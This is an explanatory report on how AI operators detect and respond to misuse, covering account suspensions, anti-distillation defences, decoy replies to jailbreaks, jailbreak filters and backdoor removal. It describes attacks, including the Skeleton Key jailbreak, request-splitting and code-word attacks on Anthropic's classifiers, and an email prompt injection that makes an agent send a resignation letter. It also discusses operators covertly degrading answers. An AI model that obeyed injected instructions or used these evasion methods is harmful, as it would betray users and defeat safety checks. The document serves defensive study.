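On 8 November 2026, many ChatGPT users complained on social media that OpenAI had closed their accounts. 机器之心 found that many of the complaints came from people who had shared accounts, resold access or subscribed through countries with lower prices. Other affected users had student or expensive Pro accounts, and some said they had only used the free version to look at research papers. OpenAI had made no statement about the closures when 机器之心 published its article. Because these are users' own reports, they can't establish how many honest people lost accounts or why.

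In an earlier, clearer case, OpenAI banned a security researcher for "Cyber Abuse" after they had used ChatGPT for reverse engineering (working out how a program functions by taking it apart). Eleven days later, OpenAI apologised, restored the account and said it had never prohibited reverse engineering.

Someone who depends on the service for work can lose a lot in 11 days, since suspended users may lose access to saved prompts, half-finished projects and work for clients. Users usually appeal to OpenAI through a link in the suspension email, but some users in November said they had never received one. An operator could reduce the harm by letting suspended users download their work, unless the attacker's goal is to get that work.

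Security researchers are at particular risk because their requests resemble attacks. Lee raises the same problem for distillation, where a researcher who systematically tests a model can look like someone copying it. Verified access may help these users, but only if they apply before a detector flags them.

Anthropic reports a false positive rate below 0.1 per cent for its distillation safeguards. The news reports don't say whether this is a share of requests or of users. If it is a share of requests, a programmer who sends 1,000 a month could have up to one blocked by mistake each month on average, and an operator that suspended accounts after three blocks would eventually suspend some of its most active honest customers.

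When an operator suspends a whole network of accounts at once, a single mistake affects everyone in it. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) describes OpenAI suspending whole networks when it detects coordinated copying. If an operator suspends 100 networks of 150 accounts each and is right about 95 per cent of them, it wrongly suspends everyone in about five networks, or 750 people. They might include an entire university course whose students shared an internet connection and worked on the same exercise.

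People who have never dealt with the operator can also be affected. When a proxy service mixes distillation with ordinary requests, closing its accounts cuts off its other customers. CNA reports that the conversations Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly routed through Claude sometimes contained sensitive information. The people who wrote those conversations may not have known that Anthropic could see them.

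Identity checks and account linking reduce privacy for every user, including the vast majority who do nothing wrong. The operator has to collect documents, card details or device data and keep them long enough to compare accounts. Anthropic says it used metadata to identify specific DeepSeek researchers. The same methods could identify a journalist or dissident who has good reason to use a chatbot anonymously. Anyone who stole the records could also identify these users.

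Suspensions also cost the operator money. Anthropic says it has turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic from the networks it blocked. A smaller company might find it harder to give up paying customers.

### Moving to another provider

Attackers can continue elsewhere after a suspension, and some already use several models. The influence campaign that OpenAI described in 2025 used ChatGPT to write video prompts that seemed intended for other companies' models. Lee cites a breach of ten Mexican government bodies in which one person used both Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, so closing one account would have left the attacker with the other.

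Companies can make attacks harder by warning each other. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators of distillation with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities, and OpenAI shares similar information with other model providers. If an indicator is an IP address or a payment card, the receiving company can search its own accounts for it. But if the sender wrongly suspended a user, the receiving company may repeat the mistake, and the user could lose access to several services at once.

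Shared indicators don't help once the attacker switches to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without an account. According to The Tribune, a US government centre assessed GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, as the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date, able to build complete exploits. Suspending an account can still be worthwhile if the downloaded model is expensive to run or less capable, but the attacker loses less from a suspension as open-weight models improve.

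## Returning altered or false answers

A refusal shows an attacker that the operator has noticed something. The attacker can then change the query until an answer comes back. The OARS attack uses this method to measure how much noise it needs to get past Blacklight. An altered answer gives no such warning, so the attacker may keep paying for queries and building on results of little value.

How long false answers fool an attacker depends on the attacker's goal. A company copying a model may not notice anything until it has trained the copy. Someone making a picture to pass as another user in a face recognition system finds out at the next login. Someone who wants instructions for a chemical weapon may find out only when the weapon doesn't work, or immediately if they know enough chemistry.

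The operator still has to pay for computing every answer. False positives also do more harm than they would with a refusal, because an honest user may act on the answer, such as a false malware verdict from MalProtect.

### Misleading someone who copies a classifier

A classifier often returns a probability for every class. "70 per cent cat, 20 per cent dog, 10 per cent fox" teaches a copy more than "cat" does, because it also shows that the picture looks more like a dog than a fox. Several defences from 2020 to 2022 changed these probabilities to spoil the copy's training. Their common aim was to choose the answer *ỹ* that solves this problem:

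maximise *H*(*ỹ*), subject to ‖*ỹ* − *y*‖₁ ≤ ε.

Here *y* is the true answer, *H* measures the harm to the copy's training, and ε limits the sum of the changes to all the probabilities. The new probabilities must still add up to 1. The operator can also require the most likely class to stay the same, so that users who look only at the top class see no change.

To calculate the harm, the operator has to predict what a copy would learn from each answer *ỹ*. If the copy currently gives the probabilities *p*, standard training pushes its scores for the classes in the direction *ỹ* − *p*. Suppose the copy gives 0.40 for cat, 0.30 for dog and 0.30 for fox, and that ε is 0.4, which lets the operator move 0.2 of probability from one class to another.

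| Answer for cat, dog and fox | Push on the copy's three scores | Angle to the honest push |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 (unaltered) | +0.30, −0.10, −0.20 | 0° |
| 0.50, 0.20, 0.30 | +0.10, −0.10, 0 | 41° |
| 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | +0.10, +0.10, −0.20 | 49° |

Both altered answers still give the cat the highest probability. Moving probability to the dog damages the copy more, because training then raises its scores for cat and dog equally.

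*Prediction Poisoning* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2020) measures harm by this angle. A real training step changes all the copy's weights, not just three scores. The operator can't see those weights, so the method estimates the step on a stand-in model.

*How to Steer Your Adversary* (Mazeika, Li and Forsyth, 2022) describes gradient redirection, in which the operator chooses the direction in which to push the copy. The method measures harm by how far the training step moves in that direction. Each unit of probability given to a class has a fixed effect on this measure, so the best answer is easy to find. The operator takes as much probability as the limit allows from the class that adds least to the measure and gives it to the class that adds most.

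In the example, an operator who wants the copy to confuse cats with dogs could choose the direction (−1, +1, 0). The unaltered answer moves the copy by −0.4 in that direction, so the copy gets better at telling cats from dogs. The answer 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 doesn't move it in that direction, so the copy learns nothing about the difference. To make the copy worse at telling them apart, the operator would have to raise ε.

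Kariyappa and Qureshi (2020), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, gave misleading answers only to queries unlike the classifier's normal inputs. Their service mixes two models:

*ỹ* = (1 − α) *f*(*x*) + α *f̂*(*x*),

where *f* is the real classifier and *f̂* is a model trained to be wrong. The share α is close to 0 when the classifier is confident about a picture and close to 1 when it is not. An attacker who has no suitable pictures and sends unusual ones therefore gets mostly false answers.

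This defence misses attackers who have ordinary pictures and penalises the clinic whose camera takes dark pictures, as do the puzzles that Dziedzic and colleagues proposed. The puzzles make the clinic wait longer, but this defence could give it a wrong diagnosis.

Attackers can also discard the probabilities and train only on the top class. They lose some information but remove any alteration that left the top class unchanged. An honest user may need the probabilities. For example, a clinic that orders a biopsy whenever the probability of skin cancer exceeds 10 per cent could miss patients if the service moved 20 percentage points to another class.

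It is hard to say which of these methods worked best. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model stealing, found no earlier work that compared the defences comprehensively.

### Misleading someone who copies a language model

The most useful text for copying a language model is often its reasoning trace, the steps it writes on the way to an answer. A copy trained on traces can learn how to solve a problem as well as the solution. In *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a related method. Attackers have a model grade other models' answers and explain its criteria, how it spots errors, and how it weighs different factors.

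Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, developed a way to make traces less useful for training. They call the original model the teacher and the copy the student. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each at random according to the probabilities it gives the possible tokens. Antidistillation sampling shifts the teacher's probabilities towards tokens that would harm a student trained on them.

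The operator doesn't know what the student looks like, so it uses a small model of its own, the proxy. The method has four steps:

1. Measure the proxy's loss, meaning how badly it does on a set of problems, and calculate *g*, the direction in which changing its weights raises the loss fastest.
2. Make a second version of the proxy by moving its weights a tiny distance ε in the direction *g*. This version is slightly worse at the problems.
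3. Before each new token, run both versions on the text so far and calculate a value for every candidate: Δ(token) = [log *p*(token; worse proxy) − log *p*(token; proxy)] / ε.
4. Choose the next token with a probability proportional to exp(log *p*(token; teacher) / τ + λΔ(token)).

The temperature τ controls how random the text is, and λ sets the strength of the defence. At λ = 0, the teacher model generates text as it would without the defence.

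The third step works because of a symmetry. Savani and colleagues want to know how much the proxy's loss would rise from training it on a given token. For very small steps, this is proportional to how much the token's probability rises when the proxy gets worse, because both depend on the inner product of the same two gradients. The operator can therefore run two small models alongside the teacher instead of simulating training on every token in the vocabulary.

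Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the teacher would write "so" with probability 0.6 and "thus" with probability 0.4, that τ is 1, and that λΔ is −0.2 for "so" and +0.6 for "thus". The weights become 0.6 × *e*^(−0.2) = 0.49 and 0.4 × *e*^(0.6) = 0.73. After rescaling, the teacher writes "thus" about 60 per cent of the time. The sentence means the same but is slightly worse to learn from, and the damage comes from thousands of such choices.

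The tests used a teacher with 7 billion weights and a student with 3 billion from a different family of models. Training on the teacher's traces left the student worse than it had been before distillation, while the teacher could still solve 70 per cent of the problems. Savani and colleagues could get the same effect on the student by making the teacher's text more random, but the teacher's accuracy then fell to 20 per cent.

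The defence still lowers the teacher's accuracy by 20 per cent to lower the student's by about 40 per cent, according to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026). Few customers would accept that drop in the teacher's accuracy.

The text of the traces also gets worse. In one published sample, from a setting where the teacher solved 82 per cent of problems, the trace reads normally until a stray "beverage" near the end. In another, from a setting where the teacher solved about 71 per cent, the trace opens by repeating the word "fiber" and states that its main role is to provide XML-RPC requests, a way for programs to call each other. It then solves the problem correctly. A benchmark would count that answer as a success even though a customer would probably report a fault. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*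 (2026) therefore argues that tests should measure how fluent and usable the traces are, as well as the teacher's accuracy.

Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, leave the teacher alone and have another language model rewrite each trace before the user sees it. They require that

accuracy of a student trained on the original traces − accuracy of a student trained on the rewritten traces > δ, and

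accuracy of the teacher's original answers − accuracy of its rewritten answers ≤ ε.

As with the classifier, the aim is a large loss for the copy (δ) and a small one for the user (ε). A language model proposes several instructions for the rewriting model, proxy students are trained on the rewritten traces, and their scores are fed back so that the language model can propose better instructions. The method cut students' accuracy by up to 61.3 per cent without lowering the teacher's, and stronger students lost more. However, the students had no chance to clean up the traces or continue their training.

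### Attempts to undo the alterations

Libon and colleagues noticed that antidistillation sampling often produces repetitive passages. Deleting these passages before training significantly raised the student model's accuracy, and doing so requires no further queries or knowledge of the defence. The researchers also point out that distillers can resend a problem when an answer looks wrong, or choose which problems to use their queries on. A defence that works against one attacker may therefore fail against another with a bigger budget or access to a service with more functions.

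*The Distillation Game* (2026) likewise recommends testing defences against students that filter the data or give more weight to the most useful examples. According to Libon and colleagues, antidistillation was much less effective against such students in the paper's tests.

Defenders have tried to make the alterations harder to remove. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) changes only a few influential parts of a trace, which keeps the rest coherent and makes the changes harder to spot. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) disrupts the style of the reasoning. Even after DIPPER, a paraphrasing program from 2023, reworded the altered traces, students trained on them still did worse than normal. But DIPPER mostly swaps words and reorders sentences, so this test is weak evidence of how the method would fare against a distiller who has a modern language model rewrite every trace from scratch.

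A distiller can also keep training the copy with reinforcement learning, which has the model attempt many problems and strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This may correct bad habits picked up from altered traces. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on a small Qwen model and a small Llama model. The table shows the models' average accuracy on three collections of maths problems. The percentages in brackets show how much of its accuracy the teacher lost to the defence.

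| Traces used for the copy | Qwen, after distillation | Qwen, after further training | Llama, after distillation | Llama, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 40.3% | 12.1% | 24.3% |
| Unaltered | 38.0% | 40.6% | 18.5% | 27.9% |
| Slightly altered (10%) | 34.9% | 40.8% | 17.1% | 22.3% |
| Moderately altered (30%) | 30.7% | 41.3% | 14.0% | 21.4% |
| Heavily altered (86%) | 13.1% | 34.3% | Not tested | Not tested |

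With Qwen, the defence seemed to work until the further training closed the gap for all but the heavily altered traces. Javaheri and colleagues conclude that tests that stop after distillation can give a false sense of security.

But the Qwen result is weaker evidence than it looks, because distillation hardly helped Qwen and so left the defence little benefit to remove. After the further training, a model that had never seen the teacher's traces scored 40.3 per cent, almost as much as the one trained on unaltered traces. Distillation did help Llama, and there the defence held. Copies trained on altered traces ended up scoring below the model that had used no traces, so a distiller would have done better not to copy.

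Javaheri and colleagues acknowledge that the defence can sometimes be effective, but suggest that the Llama copies may simply have had a worse teacher. For an operator, the bigger problem is the loss of accuracy in its own model. Weaker alterations did not clearly harm the Llama copy, and the researchers doubt that any company would accept even a 10 per cent loss.

### Withholding or summarising the reasoning

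The operator can hide the reasoning trace instead of altering it. GPT, Claude and Gemini models show users the final answer and a summary of the reasoning, but not the full trace. Users can still roughly follow how the model reached its answer, and the answer is unaltered.

Attackers then try to get the hidden reasoning. According to the law and security site Lawfare, in February 2026 Google described an attack that used 100,000 queries to try to extract it from Gemini. The campaign was small compared with the 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported that month, but even a small amount of reasoning can be useful. Javaheri and colleagues trained their copies on about 8,000 problems, so 100,000 full traces would have been more than 12 times as many.

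A summary may also give away more than it seems to. Javaheri and colleagues had a weak language model write out full reasoning from the summaries and final answers of Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. The reconstructed reasoning had to be useful for training, but it didn't have to match the hidden trace. After reinforcement learning, copies trained on it did about as well as copies trained on the real traces of Claude and GPT-5 mini. The researchers had no real Gemini traces for comparison, because Google had already fixed the flaw that exposed them.

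These tests covered only maths, and the copies had 3 billion weights, far fewer than a commercial model. Javaheri and colleagues based their comparison mainly on the two harder problem collections. On the easier one, copies trained on reconstructed reasoning sometimes lost more of their earlier ability.

They argue that the problem goes beyond summaries. A mathematician who asks for a proof needs every step, and so does a company that wants to train a model to write proofs. If the operator leaves out steps, the answer becomes less useful to both. In a competitive market, customers might then move to a more useful model, even if it is easier to copy.

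Withholding answers can still make sense for a narrow subject that most customers never ask about. Javaheri and colleagues cite a case in which a rival tried to use Claude Fable 5 to improve its own model's hacking abilities, and Anthropic's limits on cybersecurity answers reportedly stopped it. Summarizing a model's reasoning also keeps any passwords and access keys in it from reaching users.

Some operators add decoys. Libon and colleagues report that leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, contained a function that silently inserts made-up tool definitions into the model's instructions. This could spoil the data of anyone who records these sessions to train a copy, because the copy might learn to call tools that don't exist. The leak shows that Anthropic built the decoy, but not how well it works. It also shows that a secret defence can become public.

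### Misleading an evasion attack or a jailbreak

An evasion attack on a classifier relies on small changes in the scores to reduce the margin, which is the lead of the correct class over the next one. Sizhe Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, alter the scores so that a step that reduces the margin appears to increase it. Their defence divides the range of possible margins into bands and reverses the order within each band.

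Suppose that in one band, from 0.4 to 0.6, the service reports a true margin *m* as 1 − *m*. An attacker who reduces the true margin from 0.55 to 0.52 sees the reported margin rise from 0.45 to 0.48, and discards a change that was helping. The correct class stays in the lead, and the reported margin is never off by more than 0.2.

An attacker who knows about the defence could take bigger steps. If the next band runs from 0.2 to 0.4, a fall in the true margin from 0.55 to 0.35 appears as a fall from 0.45 to 0.25, so the reported margin again moves in the same direction as the true one. The attacker could also move in the direction that seems worse. Altered scores have no effect on an attack that uses only the name of the winning class.

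Automated jailbreaks have a similar weakness. A program writes a request, sends it, scores the reply for signs of success and revises the request until the score is high enough. The system in *Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* sends the program a reply that looks like a successful jailbreak but contains nothing harmful. The program then stops searching and reports success.

One convincing decoy can end an attack, whereas an ordinary filter has to catch every attempt. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of getting real help, an 80 per cent chance of being caught and a 15 per cent chance of an ordinary refusal. If the service refuses whatever it catches, an attacker with 20 attempts has a 64 per cent chance of success. If it sends decoys instead, and the attacker's program accepts the first one and stops, the chance falls to at most 0.05 / (0.05 +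 0.80), or about 6 per cent, however many attempts the attacker makes.

In the researchers' tests, decoys cut the attack success rate by up to 94 per cent without reducing the model's ability to follow ordinary instructions. But the benefit depends on the program's scorer counting decoys as successes. A person who reads the reply may notice it is useless and start again, and an attacker who has collected some decoys can adjust the scorer to recognise them.

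Decoys also have to be safe for people who believe them. A nurse who asks how much of a drug is lethal may want to prevent an overdose. If the service misclassifies the question as a jailbreak and returns a false number, relying on that number could kill a patient. After a refusal, the nurse would look up the answer in a reference book.

### The US agencies' advice

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, an advisory that accuses six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation. It recommends that AI companies "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillation attempts so that the campaigns yield less.

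Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists suggested methods for altering answers. A company can limit the depth of the reasoning, reach the correct result by a different route, vary the style, or move the suspected distiller to a weaker model without saying so. It can also add random noise to its answers in a way that satisfies differential privacy, though stronger protection makes the answers less accurate.

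The methods differ in how much they would hurt an honest user. Giving a different correct route to the same result may not hurt the user at all, but answering with a weaker model will sometimes give them a wrong answer.

Accounts of the advice also differ on how sure the company should be. The advisory's summary refers to "suspected" attempts. *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026) describes the advice as applying to "high-confidence" malicious requests, and Help Net Security reports that companies can alter answers without notice once they have confirmed malicious distillation. The difference matters because, in the earlier example where 2 per cent of sessions were hostile, about a third of the sessions the detector flagged were honest.

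The same advisory warns that distillers use "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks to detect defensive countermeasures," so an operator who alters answers should expect the distiller to check them. Distillers also spread requests across several providers and switch automatically when one route stops working.

Large alterations are easy to find this way. If a model normally solves 90 per cent of a set of problems, a distiller who sends 200 of them expects about 180 correct answers, give or take about four. If alterations lower the accuracy to 80 per cent, only about 160 will be right, and the distiller will know something has changed. A drop to 87 per cent would mean about 174 correct answers, which could be chance. With 2,000 problems, even that drop would stand out, and 2,000 queries are a small share of a campaign of millions.

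An alteration that leaves the final answers correct would pass this test. To detect it, the distiller would have to compare the wording of traces from different accounts, or train a small copy and see how well it performs. Both take more work, so the operator gains time even if the distiller eventually detects the alteration.

### Honest users who are not told

When an operator closes an account, the user knows about it and can appeal. The security researcher whom OpenAI banned by mistake got the account back after 11 days. If OpenAI had quietly moved the researcher to a weaker model instead, the researcher might have blamed the poor answers on the model and never complained.

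The operator also loses information. Complaints are one of the few ways to discover false positives, and users can't complain about a restriction they don't know about. The operator might take their silence as proof that its detector is accurate.

SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that honest heavy users, whose traffic can resemble a distillation campaign, may wonder whether they are getting worse answers than they pay for, now that the advisory has made the practice public.

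The main argument against warning suspects is that, as SecureWorld explains, a distiller who learned of the switch could detect the altered answers and work around them. This is a good reason not to tell distillers, but it doesn't help honest customers who are wrongly suspected. It is also weaker if the distiller tests answers anyway, because the secrecy then mostly misleads people who don't test them.

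The agencies make an exception for AI safety researchers and outside evaluators, whom they advise companies to tell when a model changes. Otherwise, an evaluator could test the weaker model and publish the results under the stronger one's name, or miss a dangerous ability that ordinary customers can still use. But the company has to know who the evaluators are. An independent researcher who has never registered would get no notice, and distillers have reason to pose as researchers, as they already did in Anthropic's access programs.

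Using antidistillation sampling for everyone would lower the quality of all answers, whereas altering only suspects' answers spares most customers. But the harm then falls entirely on a small group who can't see it and will often be the same people each time.

An operator can reduce the harm by altering answers only in ways that keep them correct, and only after several independent signs of an attack. It can also avoid altering answers on subjects such as medicine, where a mistake could injure someone. Another option is the visible fallback that Anthropic uses for Claude Fable 5. This gives up secrecy but lets an honest user object.

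As a compromise, the company could state in its terms of service that it may alter answers to suspected distillers, without telling anyone when it does. Distillers would then have to check all the data they collect, including unaltered answers. But a customer who gets a strange answer still couldn't tell whether the model had made a mistake or the company had altered the answer.

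## Repairing the weakness and undoing the damage

Query limits, suspensions and false answers all leave the weakness in place, so another attacker can use it from a new account. Some attacks are much easier to recover from than others. A jailbreak may need only a better filter, whereas an agent that followed a stranger's instructions may have sent emails that nobody can unsend.

### Learning from a single jailbreak

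Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, assume that attackers will always find new jailbreaks, since they have publicly broken some leading defences within hours of release. They therefore measured how well an operator can block a new jailbreak after seeing it once. Their best method has four steps:

1. The operator notices a jailbreak that worked, for example by reviewing answers after sending them.
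2. A language model summarises the trick and writes variants that use it to ask for other kinds of harmful help. Peng and colleagues generated 1,000 for each type of jailbreak.
3. The operator retrains an input filter, a smaller model that checks requests before the main model answers them, on these variants and an equal number of harmless prompts.
4. The operator adjusts the filter's threshold so that the system refuses about as many requests as before.

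In a jailbreak called Skeleton Key, the user tells the model to answer every request and only add the word "Warning" before anything harmful. The variants used to train the filter keep this instruction but ask about different crimes, so the filter can learn to recognise the trick whatever the topic.

Peng and colleagues tested six types of jailbreak on GPT-4o and two small open-weight models. They also tested altered versions of these jailbreaks that the filter had not seen. For the type that hides the request in a code, they trained the filter on requests written as shifted letters or numbers and tested it on Morse code. After one example of each type, the retrained filter cut the attack success rate by an average of 99.6 per cent on the original types and 93.6 per cent on the altered versions.

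Generating more variants made this filter much more effective. When the researchers retrained it only on the jailbreaks they had observed, about 12 per cent of attacks across both tests still succeeded, compared with about 1.3 per cent when they generated 1,000 variants per type.

A simpler method has a language model write search patterns that match the wording of the jailbreak. It cut the success of the original attacks more than 15-fold after one example, but did much worse on altered versions of them. For example, a pattern for "Warning" would miss an attack that uses "Caution" instead.

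All five tested methods made the systems refuse more harmless requests. Peng and colleagues describe the increase as minimal for the retrained filter. They measured it on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and took the filter's harmless training prompts from the same collection. They acknowledge that the filter may have done well partly because it had adapted to WildChat. A company whose customers write differently might see more harmless requests refused.

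A filter trained on many bad variants might also learn to refuse harmless questions. When the researchers asked the language model for a new version of a jailbreak about bombs, it once wrote a harmless request for a device that warns the neighbourhood of an emergency.

Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know about the method may find ways to exploit it, but did not test this. For instance, an attacker might send jailbreaks that closely resemble a competitor's ordinary requests, so that the retrained filter blocks those requests too.

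### Harm before the repair

If a jailbreak produces *r* harmful answers an hour, the number that get out before the repair is

*r* × (hours until the operator notices + hours until the new filter is running).

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that users get 50 harmful answers an hour, the operator notices after ten hours, and retraining the model takes two more. Users will have received 600 harmful answers by the time retraining is done. Retraining in one hour instead of two would prevent 50 of them, while noticing after two hours instead of ten would prevent 400.

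If an attacker uses a jailbreak to write phishing emails, an operator who blocks it after some answers get through still prevents most of the harm it might have caused over months. But a single answer with instructions for a biological weapon may be enough to cause substantial harm, and Peng and colleagues say that rapid response may be inadequate on its own in such cases. It works better when an attacker needs a long series of answers, or when people first use a new jailbreak for something minor, such as making a chatbot swear. In the second case, the operator may then find and block the jailbreak before anyone uses it for something dangerous.

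### Filters that need a new design

Retraining a filter helps only if the problem is visible in the text it checks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an Anthropic defence that uses one filter to check the user's request and another to check the model's answer as it is generated. Anthropic trains both on artificial examples based on a "constitution" that defines harmful and permissible content. To cover a new threat, the company can change the constitution and generate new examples.

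*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two ways around this defence. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters pieces of a forbidden question through a long computer program and asks the model to reassemble the question and answer it. In an output obfuscation attack, the user has the model replace revealing words, for example by calling chemicals "food flavorings". The answer then looks like a harmless recipe to the output filter, because the filter doesn't receive the request that explains the code words.

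These tricks also make the answers worse. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2 per cent of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 32.3 and 49 per cent under two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer. Cunningham and colleagues are not much reassured by this, because the gap between the two attacks suggests that other attacks could preserve more of the model's ability.

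An exchange classifier, which reads each part of the answer together with the request, replaced the two filters. It was harder to fool but needed about 50 per cent more computing power. To reduce this, a first stage that used little computing power checked all traffic and passed only suspicious exchanges to a more accurate classifier.

In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula that calculates a score from the numbers the main model already computes while writing. The probe averages its scores over recent tokens, so one alarming word doesn't stop an answer. When the score is high enough, a separate classifier reads the exchange, and the system combines the two results:

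final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Suppose the system blocks any exchange with a final score above 0. If the probe gives a question about pesticides a score of 2 and the classifier gives it −3, the final score is −0.25 and the user gets an answer.

Anthropic paid outside testers to attack each version with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the table, a serious jailbreak is one that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the questions.

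| Version | Computing cost (old filters = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old input and output filters | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is clear, but the gain in security is less certain because testers found so few serious jailbreaks. If the final version were no better than the old filters, they would have found an average of 3.7 in 198,000 queries. Assuming that discoveries are independent, they would still have found one or none about 12 per cent of the time. Anthropic also changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests.

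In about 1,700 hours of attempts, no tester found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions against the final version. The paid testers had not found one against the two classifiers in sequence either, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

The refusal rate of 0.05 per cent, or 500 per million requests, comes from a trial on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of the refused requests may have been harmful, so the false positive rate should be lower.

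### Searching for prompt injections first

An operator can also search for new attacks itself. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company does this for Atlas, a browser with an agent that can read web pages, click and type for its user.

OpenAI trained a language model to write prompt injections by rewarding it when they worked. Before settling on an attack, this model can try it on a simulated copy of the agent, read the agent's reasoning and revise the attack. This gives it an advantage over outside attackers, who can't see that reasoning.

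In one attack, an email in the user's inbox contains hidden instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asks an AI agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent reads the email, follows the instructions and sends the letter.

OpenAI then trains the agent to ignore the new attacks. It also uses records of these attacks to improve its monitoring and other safeguards outside the model. In December 2025, it released an update to all Atlas users after its automated attacker found a new class of prompt injections. OpenAI says it can use the same process for attacks by outsiders.

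This approach avoids the delay in rapid response if OpenAI finds an attack before anyone uses it. The company says its attacker found strategies that were absent from its human testing and outside reports. But that doesn't show how many attacks its attacker missed that outsiders knew about. OpenAI could measure this by counting how many attacks reported by outsiders were already in its own collection. In its account, OpenAI gives no success rates before or after the update, and says prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

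### Removing poisoned data

A filter can block inputs that exploit poisoned training data, but the weakness remains in the model. To remove it, the operator has to find the planted examples and undo what the model learned from them.

Suppose an email provider trains its spam filter on 100,000 messages, including 500 spam messages planted by an attacker. Each planted message contains the phrase "blue lantern" and is labeled "harmless". This is a backdoor attack, because the filter works normally until a message contains the phrase. The provider might first notice the problem when one obvious spam message gets through.

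*Poison Forensics* (Shawn Shan et al., 2022) describes a way to trace a mistake caused by an attack back to the training examples responsible. The method divides the training examples into groups and tests whether the model would still make the mistake without what it learned from a given group. If it would, that group probably didn't cause the mistake. Repeating this process narrows the search to the examples that did.

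*Delta-Influence* (2024) uses influence functions, which estimate how one training example affects one of the model's answers. In the standard version, the influence of a training example *z* on the answer to an input *x* is

*I*(*z*, *x*) = −∇*L*(*x*) · *H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*).

Here *L* is the model's loss on an example, ∇*L* is the direction in which changing the weights raises the loss fastest, and *H* describes how that direction changes as the weights change. For the spam message, the operator calculates *L*(*x*) as if "harmless" were the right label. A strongly negative result then means that training on *z* pushed the model towards the mistake, so *z* is suspect. For a model with a million weights, *H* has a trillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

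Once the operator has identified all the poisoned examples, deleting them and retraining the model from scratch removes their effect, but this can be very expensive for a large model. Machine unlearning tries to reach the same result more cheaply by adjusting the existing model. Researchers first developed it so that companies could honour requests to delete personal data, where the company knows exactly which examples to remove.

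After an attack, the operator may find only some of the poisoned examples. If the email provider finds 300 of the 500 planted messages and retrains without them, the other 200 can teach the new filter the same backdoor. Schoepf and Foster (2024) note in *Potion* that retraining, normally the gold standard for unlearning, therefore fails here. An existing unlearning method called SSD weakens the parts of a model that matter most for the examples it should forget. Schoepf and Foster adapted it to work from an incomplete set of poisoned examples. Their version lowered the model's accuracy by an average of 1.41 per cent, compared with 5.68 per cent for the original.

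Unlearning can fail even when the operator has found all the poison. *MUBox* (2025) tests several methods on image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures. In one test, the attacker gave wrong labels to 2,500 or 5,000 of them. One unlearning method kept the classifier accurate on other pictures when removing 2,500 examples, but not when removing 5,000. The results also varied widely depending on whether the attacker used wrong labels or backdoors. An operator that uses unlearning therefore has to check both that the poison no longer works and that the model still performs its normal task.

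Attackers can also target the repair process. *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes an attack in which users submit specially designed training data and later ask the company to delete it. The data make some unlearning methods run much more slowly, so processing these requests uses up the company's computing power. Honest users would then wait longer for their own data to be deleted.

### Replacing a leaked classifier

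An attacker who steals an image classifier's weights can use them offline to prepare doctored pictures, calculating which changes best fool the classifier. Changing the server's passwords may prevent another theft, but it doesn't stop these pictures from working. Retraining the classifier in the usual way may not help much either, because an attack that fools one model often fools a similar one.

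In *Post-breach Recovery*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2022) propose replacing the leaked classifier with a version that lets the operator recognise attacks designed against the leaked one. The attacker tunes each picture to the leaked version, so the picture should fit that version better than its replacement. The operator has both versions and can check for this difference.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the leaked version of a face recognition system gives a stranger's doctored portrait a score of 0.99 for Alice, while the new version gives it only 0.65. A genuine portrait of Alice gets 0.97 from the leaked version and 0.96 from the new one. An operator that refuses pictures whose scores differ by more than 0.2 would stop the stranger and let Alice in. It might also refuse a genuine portrait taken in bad light, because the two versions might score it very differently.

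The comparison works only while the attacker lacks the new version. An attacker who steals both versions can look for a picture that fits both equally well, and the operator then needs a third version. An attacker who can query the new version could use the answers to adjust a picture made on the old one, so the operator would still need stateful detection to notice those queries.

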